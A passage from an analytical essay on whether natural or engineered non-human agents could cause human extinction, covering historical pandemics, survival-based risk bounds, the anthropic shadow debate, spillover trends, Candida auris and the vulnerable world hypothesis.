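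"Extermination" is probably the wrong word for what happened to the Neanderthals. Most people outside Africa get about 2 per cent of their DNA from them, so Neanderthals and modern humans had children together, and some Neanderthal groups may have merged into larger modern human ones. If competition ended the rest, it could have done so through slightly lower birth rates over a hundred generations, without anyone intending or noticing it. No living animal competes with people in this way. The Neanderthals also numbered perhaps a few tens of thousands, and a small loss of fertility or territory is far more dangerous to a population of that size than to one of billions.

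### The worst epidemics in human history

The Black Death reached Europe in 1347 and killed between a third and a half of the population in about five years. Plague meets several of the conditions for causing extinction. It persists in wild rodents, and fleas carry it to people. Untreated, the bubonic form kills about half of those who catch it, and the pneumonic form, which spreads between people through the air, kills almost all. Yet some districts suffered much less than others, and Iceland escaped until 1402 because no infected ship had reached it. Plague kept returning to Europe for more than three centuries, but the population recovered and then exceeded its old level.

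The epidemics in the Americas after 1492 were worse. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that diseases from Europe killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population. As on Christmas Island, newcomers carried infections that they mostly survived but that the local population had never been exposed to. The 90 per cent covers deaths from smallpox, measles, influenza and other infections, which arrived in succession over more than a century, among people whom colonists were also killing, enslaving and driving from their land. Historians disagree widely about how many people lived in the Americas in 1492, and so about the size of the loss. Some small peoples disappeared, but millions of indigenous Americans survived, and their descendants now number in the tens of millions.

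Loss on this scale happened partly because the two hemispheres had long been separated. Few populations today are isolated enough to have missed all the common infections. However, nearly everyone would lack immunity to a completely new germ.

In 1918 steamships and troop movements carried a new influenza to almost every inhabited region within months. Estimates of the deaths range from 17.4 million to 100 million, or between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's population. The virus reached Western Samoa on a ship from New Zealand and killed about a fifth of the people there. American Samoa, less than 100 kilometres away, kept ships out and had no deaths. Its governor had no vaccine or effective drug, but he had heard what was happening elsewhere and had the power to stop the boats. Frogs and rats cannot learn of a distant outbreak and act to keep it out.

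### Could a natural pandemic kill everyone?

A sufficiently contagious disease might burn out and still leave too few people to continue the species. Suppose everyone on Earth mixed at random, like the rats in the example, and a disease killed everyone it infected. If each case at first infected three people, about 490 million people would escape infection. With ten, about 370,000 would escape, and with fifteen, which is typical of measles in a population without immunity, only about 2,500 would. Some published estimates of the smallest group that could continue the species are higher than 2,500.

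People do not mix evenly across the world. A villager in the Andes meets almost nobody from Siberia, and many communities would shut themselves off once they heard that a disease was killing people. No known disease is both as contagious as measles and certain to kill. Measles kills a small percentage of those infected. Rabies kills nearly everyone who develops symptoms, but it hardly ever spreads from person to person. Because immune systems differ, some people tend to survive even very lethal infections.

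HIV comes closer to the dangerous pattern than influenza or plague. Without treatment it kills almost everyone it infects, and people can spread it for years before they feel ill. Because it is sexually transmitted, its spread does not depend much on how crowded a place is. It has killed more than 40 million people, and in Eswatini, the worst affected country, over a quarter of adults were infected. But many people have few sexual partners or none, which kept most of the population from being exposed. HIV also kills slowly, so researchers had time to develop effective treatment, which arrived about fifteen years after doctors first described AIDS. A disease that spread through the air for years before causing symptoms would be much harder to stop. No such disease that kills nearly everyone it infects has arisen naturally, though engineers might some day try to make one.

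ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks it very unlikely that a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction, and knows of no credible work that describes a plausible way for it to happen. The animal cases support this judgement, because the best-documented victims were isolated, confined to small ranges or already rare, and none could understand what was killing them. Humanity's long survival also suggests that the yearly risk from natural diseases is very low.

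David Manheim's *Questioning Estimates of Natural Pandemic Risk* (2018) argues that the chance of a very large natural pandemic is more uncertain than the historical record suggests. The record contains only a handful of great pandemics, and those happened when there were fewer people and travel was much slower. An infected passenger can now reach another continent before showing symptoms, so the delay that protected Iceland for half a century would last a few hours. But medicine has also improved, which lowers the risk.

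Manheim's argument is a good reason to doubt that the 1918 influenza was as bad as a natural pandemic can get. It is weaker against the claim about extinction, because the pandemics he has in mind could be catastrophic and still leave most people alive. Even at the highest estimate of the 1918 death toll, a disease ten times as deadly would kill half the world's population and leave 4.1 billion people alive.

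ÓhÉigeartaigh suggests that a pandemic could still contribute to extinction in combination with another disaster. A nuclear war, for example, would destroy hospitals and laboratories and leave many survivors hungry, and hunger weakens resistance to infection. The saiga, an antelope of central Asia, provides a partial example from animals. It normally carries a bacterium that does it no harm, but in unusually warm and humid weather the same bacterium has killed up to 60 per cent of the species within weeks. Saiga numbers have since risen well above their level before the worst of these outbreaks.

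Two successive disasters that each killed 99 per cent of the people then alive would leave 820,000 survivors. A disease that needed human carriers would probably struggle to kill that share of the scattered survivors of the first disaster. One that also lived in rats, birds or livestock could reach isolated groups one after another, and without modern medicine it might go on killing for generations. To end the species, it would have to keep deaths above births in every group, including those in deserts and on remote islands where its animal hosts might not live.

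## What does humanity's long survival tell us?

Our species has lasted at least 200,000 years, nearly all of them without vaccines or any idea what caused disease. If animals, germs or other natural hazards had often been able to kill everyone, one of them would probably have done it already. This is the strongest reason to think a natural hazard is unlikely to end the species soon. It applies even to hazards nobody has identified, as long as they also threatened our ancestors.

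### How survival limits the risk

People often first estimate how likely an event is from its base rate, which is how often it has happened in the past. Human extinction has never happened, but that could be because the risk is tiny or because we have been lucky. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, therefore asked how high the yearly risk could have been without making our survival extremely unlikely.

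If the chance of extinction each year is p, the chance of surviving T years is

(1 − p)^T

If the annual risk of extinction from natural causes were 1 in 87,000, humanity would have had about a 10 per cent chance of surviving for 200,000 years. If the risk were 1 in 14,000, that chance would have been about one in a million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the annual natural risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. These limits are lower if humanity's survival is counted from an earlier date.

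| Start of the record | Years survived | Yearly risk that gives a 10% chance of surviving | Yearly risk that gives a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early *Homo sapiens* fossils, Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils, Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

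Ten per cent is the chance that our species would have survived 200,000 years if the yearly risk had been 1 in 87,000. How likely it is that the risk was that high also depends on what one had reason to believe beforehand. These risk figures are upper limits, and the true risk could be far lower. A yearly risk of 1 in 10 million would have given our species a 98 per cent chance of lasting that long, and a risk of 1 in a billion would have given it a nearly 100 per cent chance, so we can't tell from our survival which of the two is closer to the truth. The upper limit of 1 in 87,000 a year amounts to about 1 in 870 over a century.

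Several species of *Homo*, including the Neanderthals, died out during the two-million-year record, so it measures the risk to the whole family line, which continues as long as one branch does. However, the fossils of individual species suggest a similar figure. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that a typical species of hominin (humans and their extinct close relatives) lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. If those are median lifetimes and the risk was constant, a species' risk of extinction was between 1 in 900,000 and 1 in 1.4 million a year.

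Estimates based on other mammals fall in the same range. The highest that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, which gives each species about a 1 in 560,000 chance of extinction each year. Another estimate puts the annual chance at 1 in 2.5 million. Humans are probably safer than a typical mammal because they are numerous, live almost everywhere and eat almost anything, but they are also large and breed slowly, which sometimes makes a species more vulnerable.

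The bound assumes that the risk today is no higher than the average risk in the past. That can be true even if some of today's germs are new, because natural microbes have always evolved and our ancestors faced new diseases too. Their survival is therefore evidence about new natural diseases as a class.

### Could we have observed anything else?

Any species that studies its own past will find that it has not yet died out, however dangerous that past was. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that this bias leads people to underestimate the risk of the catastrophes most likely to kill everyone.

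Ćirković and colleagues give the example of a huge volcanic eruption that has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a given million years and kills everyone nine times out of ten. Out of 100 planets facing this risk, 50 would have no eruption, 45 would have one that kills everyone, and five would have one that some people survive. Of the 55 planets that still have people, only five, or one in 11, would have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption, 50 per cent, is 5.5 times as high. If the eruption always killed everyone, no survivors would find a trace of one. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that for such events people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

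That conclusion would undermine the survival bound, but Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that it ignores the evidence from survival itself. Suppose people look back over 11 periods of a million years each, find one eruption that could have caused extinction, and want to know whether the true chance of an eruption per period is one in two or one in 11. Among histories with survivors, a single eruption is about four times as likely if the chance is one in two. But surviving all 11 periods is about 280 times as likely if the chance is one in 11. Together, the two facts favour the lower figure by about 70 to 1, the same ratio as if the eruptions were harmless.

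Thomas also imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on a Mars where nothing threatens her people. Jill would exist whatever happened on Earth, so Earth's long history without a fatal eruption is good evidence for her that such eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything she knows about that history. They differ only in knowing which of the two they are, and that isn't evidence about volcanoes, so Jack should also think the risk is low.

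The worry seems convincing because it resembles a real mistake. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns almost nothing about the diet from the fact that none of them died of a heart attack before 100. If the researcher had instead randomly picked ten young people on the diet and all had reached 100, that would be good evidence for it. Thomas doesn't claim that either study matches humanity's position exactly, but the comparison shows that survival can be good evidence when nobody chose the subjects for having survived.

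Some of the remaining disagreement is about how people should reason about their place among all the observers who might exist. In Rose's online discussion of Thomas's paper, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), a commenter, Trammell, considered a case where the risk per period is equally likely to be 50 per cent or 10 per cent. After one period of survival, the probability of the higher risk falls from 50 to about 36 per cent under both of the leading theories. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, replied that if there were a second inhabited planet, one of the theories would give 38.5 per cent instead, which is still below 50, so survival would still count as evidence of safety.

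Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to correct for the selection effect. In their simplest model, early humans become able to study their past through a single chance development. Even if that development is extremely improbable, the ceiling on the yearly extinction risk rises only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. This is because when the risk is very high, the few species that survive long enough to do science are mostly those that got there unusually fast. Humans look back on 200,000 years of history, but if extinction typically came within 1,000 years, most scientists would look back on only about 1,000.

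The correction is large only if science could hardly have appeared much sooner than it did. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, because people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Thomas argues that even then no correction is needed, because if humans had to survive 200,000 years before they could ask the question, their survival is evidence that the risk was low.

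Thomas's argument is the more convincing. Accepting it also removes the support for Turchin's (2022) claim, in *A Pin and a Balloon*, that because of the selection effect, a natural catastrophe may be long overdue and surprisingly small human actions could trigger it. Without the selection effect, humanity's survival gives no reason to think a catastrophe is overdue.

### Did our ancestors nearly die out?

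A long record of survival might include narrow escapes. In 2023 Wangjie Hu and colleagues reported in *Science* that our ancestors had fallen to about 1,280 breeding individuals around 930,000 years ago and stayed near that number for about 117,000 years. They compared the genomes of more than 3,000 living people and calculated which past population sizes would best explain how common different gene variants are today. They estimated that nearly 99 per cent of the ancestral population had disappeared.

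Other geneticists have reanalysed this kind of data and argue that a history without such a crash fits about as well, which would make the crash a product of the statistical method. The signal was also much clearer in African populations than in others, although all populations should share ancestors that old. In a commentary published with the study, Nick Ashton and Chris Stringer pointed out that early humans lived in several parts of Africa, Europe and Asia at about that time. Most of those groups may have left no descendants today, so a small number of ancestors does not necessarily mean that few humans were alive.

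An earlier analysis, *Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage*, dated a much milder population decline to nearly the same time, about 980,000 years ago. It assumed that the effective population fell from 100,000 to 10,000 and used genetic data to estimate when. The severe crash is therefore best treated as unproven.

If the bottleneck happened, it came long before *Homo sapiens* and so doesn't affect the bound based on 200,000 years. It would mean our line came close to extinction at least once in two million years, but also that a very small population could survive for more than 100,000 years.

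Researchers also disagree about how much the eruption of Toba, in Indonesia, reduced the human population 74,000 years ago. Ćirković and colleagues mention the theory that it left only about 1,000 people. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues doubt this, because people in South Africa thrived both before and after the eruption, and most great apes show no matching fall in numbers. The suggested causes of these two population crashes are a harsher climate and a volcano, so neither is evidence that an animal or a germ ever came close to ending the human line.

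### Modern societies have new weaknesses

Baum (2022) argues in *Assessing natural global catastrophic risks* that the survival of hunter-gatherers is a poor guide to how modern societies would cope with a natural disaster. People 50,000 years ago did not depend on electricity, so a severe solar storm would have given them little more than a bright display of lights in the sky. Today it could damage power grids across a continent and disrupt supplies of water, fuel and food. In its summary of the paper, GCRI, Baum's research institute, lists such storms, pandemics, asteroids and comets among the natural risks that could be large. Mani, Erwin and Johnson likewise say in *Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* that the danger from natural catastrophes has grown as societies have become more complex.

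The objection is strong when applied to the collapse of civilisation but weaker when applied to extinction, since people lived without power grids for most of their history. Most survivors today would lack the skills of hunter-gatherers and would find fewer wild animals to hunt, but there would initially be far more survivors than there were hunter-gatherers. GCRI itself names the relative importance of extinction and collapse as an important uncertainty.

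The record of human survival limits how large a natural risk one can reasonably claim, even where modern conditions have increased that risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of someone who believes natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending the species each year. That person must also believe that modern life has made natural disease at least 14 times as dangerous as it was for our ancestors, or 870 times if the strictest bound is right. The added danger from air travel would have to outweigh the protection from medicine, quarantine and a much larger population by that margin.

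### Dangers that did not exist before

For a danger that our ancestors never faced, the record begins when the danger does. Suppose that a new technology appeared 50 years ago, about when genetic engineering did, and that it has a 1 in 1,000 chance per century of causing human extinction. The chance that people would still be alive today is

(1 − 0.001)^0.5 ≈ 0.9995

or 99.95 per cent. If the technology were perfectly safe, the chance would be 100 per cent. Someone who at first thought the two possibilities equally likely should now put the probability of the dangerous one at 49.99 per cent instead of 50, so half a century of survival has taught that person almost nothing.

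Much larger risks would also be hard to detect. If the chance of extinction were 10 per cent per century, people would have had a 95 per cent chance of surviving the first 50 years, and the same person's estimate would fall only from 50 to 48.7 per cent. By the standard that gave 1 in 87,000 for natural risks, 50 years of survival give a ceiling of about 1 in 22 a year, which would mean a 99 per cent chance of extinction within a century. People would have to survive the danger for about 230,000 years to bring the ceiling down to 1 in 1,000 per century.

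Past safety is therefore a good guide to the risk from wild animals and natural germs, but a very poor guide to the risk from mirror bacteria or a machine that can plan. An engineered version of an existing germ falls in between, because our ancestors' survival is relevant only as far as the germ still faces the same limits as its natural relatives, such as needing a living host.

None of this shows that a new danger is likely, since people would also have survived the last 50 years if the danger were zero. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, but they call this judgement much more speculative than their upper bound on natural risk. One of their examples is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause human extinction,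 the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious upper bound for all natural risks together. If only one in 10,000 would, Kennedy's lower odds give a risk of 1 in 30,000, which is below that bound.

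## Does growing power over nature make the danger greater or smaller?

Humanity's survival so far is almost no evidence about dangers that people have only just become able to create. Anyone who thinks those dangers are growing needs a different argument, and the usual one starts from human power over nature. Wells used a simple version when he imagined settlers killing the birds that kept driver ants in check. In general terms, it has two premises and a conclusion:

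1. Natural checks and barriers have kept agents that could kill everyone rare, or have stopped them from arising at all.
2. People now remove, bypass or redesign those checks faster than they learn what the effects will be.
3. The future risk of human extinction from a non-human agent is therefore higher than the past suggests.

Both premises could be true and the conclusion still false, because people also build protections, such as vaccines, that may more than replace the natural checks people remove. So the argument also assumes that danger is growing faster than protection. And it supports a higher risk of extinction only if the lost checks had been preventing extinction, when some may only have kept disasters small.

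### More contact with animal diseases

Most new human diseases come from animals, a transfer biologists call "spillover". Farming has multiplied the opportunities for it. *Pathogens and planetary change* (Carlson, Brookson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that livestock weigh about 630 million tonnes in total, compared with 390 million for people and 20 million for wild mammals. In nearly half of modern pandemics, a new influenza strain infected poultry or other livestock before it reached people.

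People sometimes remove a natural check much as Wells imagined. In the northeastern United States, the break-up of forests has favoured the white-footed mouse, which readily infects ticks with Lyme disease, over the opossum, which does not. The decline of red foxes has also left more mice alive. But Lyme disease seldom kills and does not spread from person to person, so losing these checks has done limited harm. Clearing land can also reduce a disease. Carlson and colleagues note that dengue fever replaces malaria in Brazil as countryside becomes city.

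Meadows, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Historical trends demonstrate a pattern of increasingly frequent and severe spillover events*, tried to find out whether spillover is becoming more common. Doctors now detect outbreaks they would once have missed, so the team left out the diseases most affected by better detection, including influenza, insect-borne infections and viruses that cause many cases every year. That left Ebola, Marburg, Nipah, Machupo and the first SARS virus, which caused 75 outbreaks and 17,232 deaths between 1963 and 2019. The number of outbreaks rose by about 5 per cent a year and the number of deaths by 8.7 per cent. At those rates, 2050 would have four times as many outbreaks as 2020 and 12 times as many deaths.

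The estimate for deaths depends heavily on the West African Ebola epidemic that began in 2013. Without it, deaths grew by 5.1 per cent a year, which would make the 2050 figure about four and a half times that of 2020. Even the steeper trend, which includes the epidemic, leads to a toll far short of extinction. If the recorded deaths had followed it exactly, these viruses would have killed about 1,500 people in 2020 and would kill about 18,000 in 2050, roughly 3 per cent of malaria's present yearly toll. But a single event can greatly exceed such a trend. COVID-19, which the team excluded, has killed at least 7 million people and probably more than twice that number.

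Other researchers doubt that anyone has shown a large increase. Weiss and Sankaran (2022), in *Emergence of epidemic diseases*, describe two groups of scientists who cited the same 2008 dataset, one as evidence of a steady two new viruses a year and the other as evidence of an unprecedented rate. They also report that new RNA viruses from animals have been discovered at a broadly constant rate since 1950. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* calls the World Health Organization's claim that epidemics are becoming more frequent "poorly founded".

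*Distinguishing True Spillover Trends from Surveillance Bias in Detected Cases*, a 2026 preprint by Gilbertson, Holmes and colleagues, tested three statistical methods on simulated outbreaks with a known true rate. All three could show an increase when the true rate was stable. The methods also failed when the same cause drove both infection and detection. For example, a new road through a forest may bring hunters closer to bats and also bring a clinic that can diagnose the hunters' infections.

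Leaving out the worst-affected diseases reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Scientists identified Marburg virus in 1967, Ebola in 1976 and Nipah in 1999, so for part of the period that Meadows and colleagues studied, nobody could have tested for most of these viruses. Spillover has probably increased, because people, livestock and wild animals now have more contact with one another, but reporting the growth rates to decimal places makes them look much more certain than they are.

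Climate change may increase contact between species. *Climate change increases cross-species viral transmission risk* (2022) simulated how 3,139 mammal species would move by 2070 as the climate and land use changed. It predicted that species meeting for the first time would pass viruses to each other about 4,000 times, with bats responsible for most of the transfers. Keeping warming below 2°C would not reduce the number. These transfers would be between wild mammals, but some could bring a virus closer to infecting people.

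Few spillovers become pandemics, because a virus must both infect a person and spread well enough between people to keep going. According to *Characteristics of the 100 largest modern zoonotic disease outbreaks*, the typical outbreak involves fewer than 100 cases. Rabies kills at least 50,000 people a year, nearly all infected by dogs, without starting a chain of infection among humans. *Host jumps need not be common just because spillover is* (Yuksel and Mideo, 2026) discusses new research that casts doubt on whether the germs that spill over most often are the likeliest to establish themselves in people. If a germ has already spilled over thousands of times without establishing itself, another thousand spillovers may add little risk.

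### Fast travel

Distance used to protect people by slowing the spread of disease, and sometimes a disease died out in one place before anyone carried it to the next. *Infectious disease in an era of global change* reports that the number of airline flights has doubled since 2000. Weiss and Sankaran estimate that HIV took about 50 years to become a pandemic after it passed from chimpanzees to people, while the virus that causes COVID-19 took three or four months. Much of that difference comes from how the two viruses spread, but a respiratory virus could not have reached every continent so quickly in the age of sailing ships. *The accelerated infectious disease risk in the Anthropocene* finds that outbreaks have become more numerous and affect more countries, although better reporting could also explain some of this.

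Travel also spreads immunity. In a 2019 mathematical model by Robin Thompson and colleagues, frequent travel could make a severe pandemic less likely, because people who had caught a milder related strain had some protection against the dangerous one. This would not help against a germ unlike any that people had been exposed to before.

People can also restore distance by cutting travel. In April 2020, airline passenger traffic was more than 90 per cent below its level a year earlier. The COVID-19 virus had already spread around the world, so the restrictions came too late to contain it, but they would have slowed any disease that arrived later. This protection would fail against a disease that spread silently for months or years, because nobody would know to stop the flights.

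### Warming and fungi

Fungi have devastated frogs and bats but rarely kill healthy people, partly because the human body is too warm for most of them. *Candidozyma auris (Candida auris) as a harbinger of novel fungal pathogens* (Schuh and Gokhale, 2026) counts 300 to 400 species that can infect humans, out of about 148,000 known. The body is about 22°C warmer than the world's average temperature, so each degree of warming narrows the gap by roughly 5 per cent. Warmer surroundings may favour heat-tolerant fungi, some of which could then live inside people.

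*Candida auris* may be the first example. Doctors in Japan identified this yeast in a patient's ear in 2009, and researchers later found it in a South Korean sample from 1996. Between 2012 and 2015, genetically distinct groups of it infected patients in South Asia, Venezuela and South Africa. The yeast resists many drugs, survives for months on hospital surfaces and kills 30 to 60 per cent of people with invasive infections.

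*On the Emergence of Candida auris* (Casadevall, Kontoyiannis and Robert, 2019) proposed that the yeast had lived in the environment until global warming made it tolerant of body heat. Most of its close relatives cannot grow at mammalian temperatures, and it prefers the skin to the warmer gut, as one might expect of a recent arrival. Researchers later found it at two wild sites in the remote Andaman Islands. This does not show that warming changed the yeast, but *Environmental Candida auris and the Global Warming Emergence Hypothesis* (Casadevall, Kontoyiannis and Robert, 2021) called its presence in the wild a necessary condition for the hypothesis, since a fungus that lived only in hospitals could not have adapted to a warming environment.

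The genetic evidence makes it harder to defend the hypothesis that warming made *Candida auris* able to infect people. *Nine Things Genomics Can Tell Us About Candida auris* argues that the common ancestor of all the fungus's groups almost certainly lived before industrial warming began. Every group can colonise skin and cause infections, so they more likely inherited this ability than acquired it separately within a few decades. Warming might still have brought an already dangerous fungus into contact with people. Casadevall and colleagues themselves doubted that warming alone could explain why several distant groups appeared at almost the same time.

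The average gap of 22°C is also a crude measure, because sunlit tropical soil was often hotter than the human body long before industrial warming. Some fungi have therefore faced selection for heat tolerance throughout human history.

A fungus that lived in soil or water would be a more serious extinction threat than most viruses because it could keep infecting people however few were left, as the chytrid fungus does with frogs. But mammals also have powerful immune systems, which warming does not weaken. *Candida auris* mostly kills people who are already very ill, and the hypothesis gives no reason to expect a fungus that could overcome healthy immune systems everywhere.

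### Organisms that evolution never produced

Natural selection favours germs that spread, whether or not they kill. Someone designing a weapon might aim to kill as many people as possible. Engineering could also produce combinations of traits that are rare or absent in nature. Mirror bacteria would be a more extreme case, since no predator or immune system has encountered anything like them.

A combination of traits may be absent from nature because it doesn't work. A germ that is better at one thing is often worse at another, and laboratory strains tend to do badly in the wild. Natural germs have also had an enormous number of generations to adapt to real hosts, while a designer would know little about how a new germ behaved until it was spreading. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists and wanted to kill on a large scale, but its biological attacks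 failed.

That failure is less reassuring now, because biological tools have become cheaper and more powerful. Reading a human genome cost roughly 100 million dollars in 2001 and now costs less than 1,000. A pandemic could also start by accident. In 1977 an influenza strain reappeared that was almost identical to strains from around 1950, and many virologists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. It killed perhaps 700,000 people. The virus had evolved naturally, so the episode shows that human error can restart a pandemic, but not that anyone can make a germ worse than the natural ones.

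### The vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, and Bostrom thinks this is partly luck. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large industrial plants, but physicists could not have known this before studying the problem. If anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from household materials, somebody would probably have destroyed a city, and then others would have done the same.

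The number of people who can use a dangerous technology matters even if their intentions stay the same. Suppose each person able to release a deadly organism has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in a given year. With 100 such people, the chance of at least one release is about 1 per cent a year. With 10,000, it is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

or 63 per cent.

Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and the world cannot reliably solve problems that require all states to cooperate. He considers far more intensive policing and stronger global government as remedies, but acknowledges that both could enable tyranny. Many readers will think that a permanent surveillance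 state is itself a disaster, and it would be strange to accept one as protection against an invention that may not exist.

The urn comparison also makes each invention seem separate from the others, even though a later invention, such as a vaccine, can make an earlier danger much less serious. Bostrom allows for this by recommending that people develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. His definition of devastation is also much broader than extinction. It includes the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, which would leave about 7 billion people alive.

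RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), required by the U.S. Congress, examined AI, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics, asteroids and comets, and supervolcanoes. It judged that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade. This fits the argument that growing power increases the danger, because human activity strongly affects the first four threats but does not make impacts or eruptions more frequent. Like Bostrom's hypothesis, though, the assessment mainly concerns catastrophes that many people would survive.

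### What people have gained

Growing power has also made infection much less deadly. Infectious diseases killed about 800 of every 100,000 Americans in 1900 and 36 of every 100,000 in 1980, after improvements in water, food, housing, vaccines and drugs. In 1980 the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated. Weiss and Sankaran recall that many people then expected to conquer infectious disease altogether, until AIDS and drug resistance ended that optimism.

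*Global rise in human infectious disease outbreaks* (Smith, Goldberg and colleagues, 2014) analysed 12,102 outbreaks of 215 diseases between 1980 and 2013. Both the number of outbreaks and the number of diseases causing them rose. But the share of people infected in outbreaks fell after 1990, once the researchers allowed for the growth of the internet, which makes outbreaks easier to report. They suggest that prevention, early detection and treatment were improving. The decline was clear for diseases that spread only among humans, but they found none for diseases that come from animals. Protection therefore seems to have worked best against familiar diseases, which are the least relevant to extinction.

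COVID-19 was a harder test. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain authorised a vaccine that December. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated that vaccines prevented at least 14 million deaths in their first year of use. Their rapid development depended on years of earlier work on related coronaviruses. Many poor countries waited much longer for doses.

A vaccine that takes eleven months could still come too late. An epidemic that doubled every three days without slowing would grow from one case to 8.2 billion in about 100 days. Real epidemics slow down as people recover or avoid each other, but masks, clean air and isolation would still have to hold back a very fast disease until a vaccine was ready. These measures work against many germs, including unfamiliar ones.

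Technology has also made the human population much larger. There may have been only a few hundred thousand people 70,000 years ago, so a disaster that killed all but one in every few hundred would have left about 1,000. Today it would have to kill all but one in 8.2 million to leave that many. People also live in a wider range of environments, and wealthier countries can store food and support those who stay at home. However, an epidemic that kept enough workers away from power stations would also shut down the hospitals and vaccine factories that need their electricity.

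### Is intelligence self-defeating?

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, extends the argument from growing power by locating the danger in general intelligence itself. Intelligence lets a species change its surroundings in ways it cannot fully predict, and Klotz argues that every major ability it provides can also be used destructively. Genetic engineering, for example, can cure diseases or create them. Humans took about 290,000 years to develop agriculture but only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons, and Klotz suggests that any intelligent species might soon acquire the means to destroy itself.

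Klotz supports this by pointing to how life without intelligence has fared. Horseshoe crabs have existed for 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, without endangering themselves. Animals that survived mass extinctions tended to be small and able to eat many things, and researchers have not found that intelligence helped. Larger-brained mammals today face a higher risk of extinction because they breed more slowly, although birds with relatively large brains are less likely to die in a given year.

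The comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair because they are a group of many species, most of which have died out, while *Homo sapiens* is a single species. Klotz admits a related problem, that ancient groups alive today are by definition the ones that survived. Mass extinctions are also weak evidence about humans, because none of the animals involved could understand what was happening or act to prevent it. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by deliberately crashing a spacecraft into it.

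A species without intelligence can also be a danger to itself. Cyanobacteria, which Klotz praises for lasting billions of years, filled the air with oxygen that was poisonous to much of the life at the time. Some geologists think the oxygen also destroyed greenhouse gases and brought on a global ice age, which would have threatened the cyanobacteria too.

Klotz thinks the most serious objection is that people can prevent extinction, but replies that they create dangers faster than they learn to control them. The history of nuclear weapons supports that claim better than that of infection, since vaccines and sanitation cut deaths long before anyone could engineer a germ. The broader conclusion also rests on only one technological species, whose history is unfinished. Klotz calls the evolutionary case suggestive rather than conclusive, and it can't be used to estimate how likely extinction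 is.

### How protection could keep ahead

Protection doesn't have to remove every danger, but it does have to keep improving. If the risk of extinction stayed at 1 in 1,000 a year, humanity would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years, and its chance of surviving would keep falling towards zero. If the risk instead halved every 50 years, the total over all future time would be limited. The expected number of fatal events would be

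0.05 + 0.025 + 0.0125 + … = 0.1

and humanity would have about a 90 per cent chance of never suffering one. These figures only illustrate the difference between a steady risk and a falling one, since nobody knows the real risk.

For the risk to keep falling, people would have to find and contain a new disease faster than it spread, even if it caused no symptoms for a long time. They would need defences that worked before anyone had identified the germ and that did not all rely on the same power grids and supply chains. Making a dangerous organism would also have to remain harder than defending against it, or very few people could have the ability to make one. Surveillance and vaccine research have helped people respond faster. There is much less evidence that defending against a dangerous organism will remain easier than making one, because nobody has had to defend against an engineered pandemic.

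### More disasters, or extinction?

Farming, air travel and warming can make epidemics more frequent, but they usually leave most of the barriers to human extinction in place. Suppose a disease must get past four independent barriers, such as distance and immunity, to kill everyone, and has a 1 in 100 chance of passing each. The chance that it passes all four is 1 in 100 million. If people make one barrier five times easier to pass, the chance rises to 1 in 20 million.

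If an engineered organism could bypass three of the four barriers at once, the chance would rise to 1 in 100. The figures are invented and real barriers are not independent, but the example shows why a redesigned organism could matter more for extinction than a large increase in natural spillover. There is good evidence that people are weakening particular natural checks, which is a reason to expect more disasters. More frequent disasters are also more likely to coincide. If two independent kinds of disaster each became twice as common, both would strike in the same year about four times as often.

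The case for a higher risk of extinction depends mostly on whether people can make something that escapes nearly all natural checks at once, and whether they do so before they can stop it.

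## Could a self-replicating organism or machine made by people do it?

Mirror bacteria, which do not currently exist, are the clearest example of something people might make that would escape nearly all natural checks at once. In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in the *Science* article *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* that such bacteria could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants, and that nobody could remove them from the environment once they had spread. A 299-page technical report accompanied the article. Several of the scientists had earlier hoped to create mirror organisms themselves.

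In the 1980s some engineers gave a similar warning about "gray goo", swarms of tiny machines that would turn living matter into copies of themselves. The warning lost most of its support within twenty years.

### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

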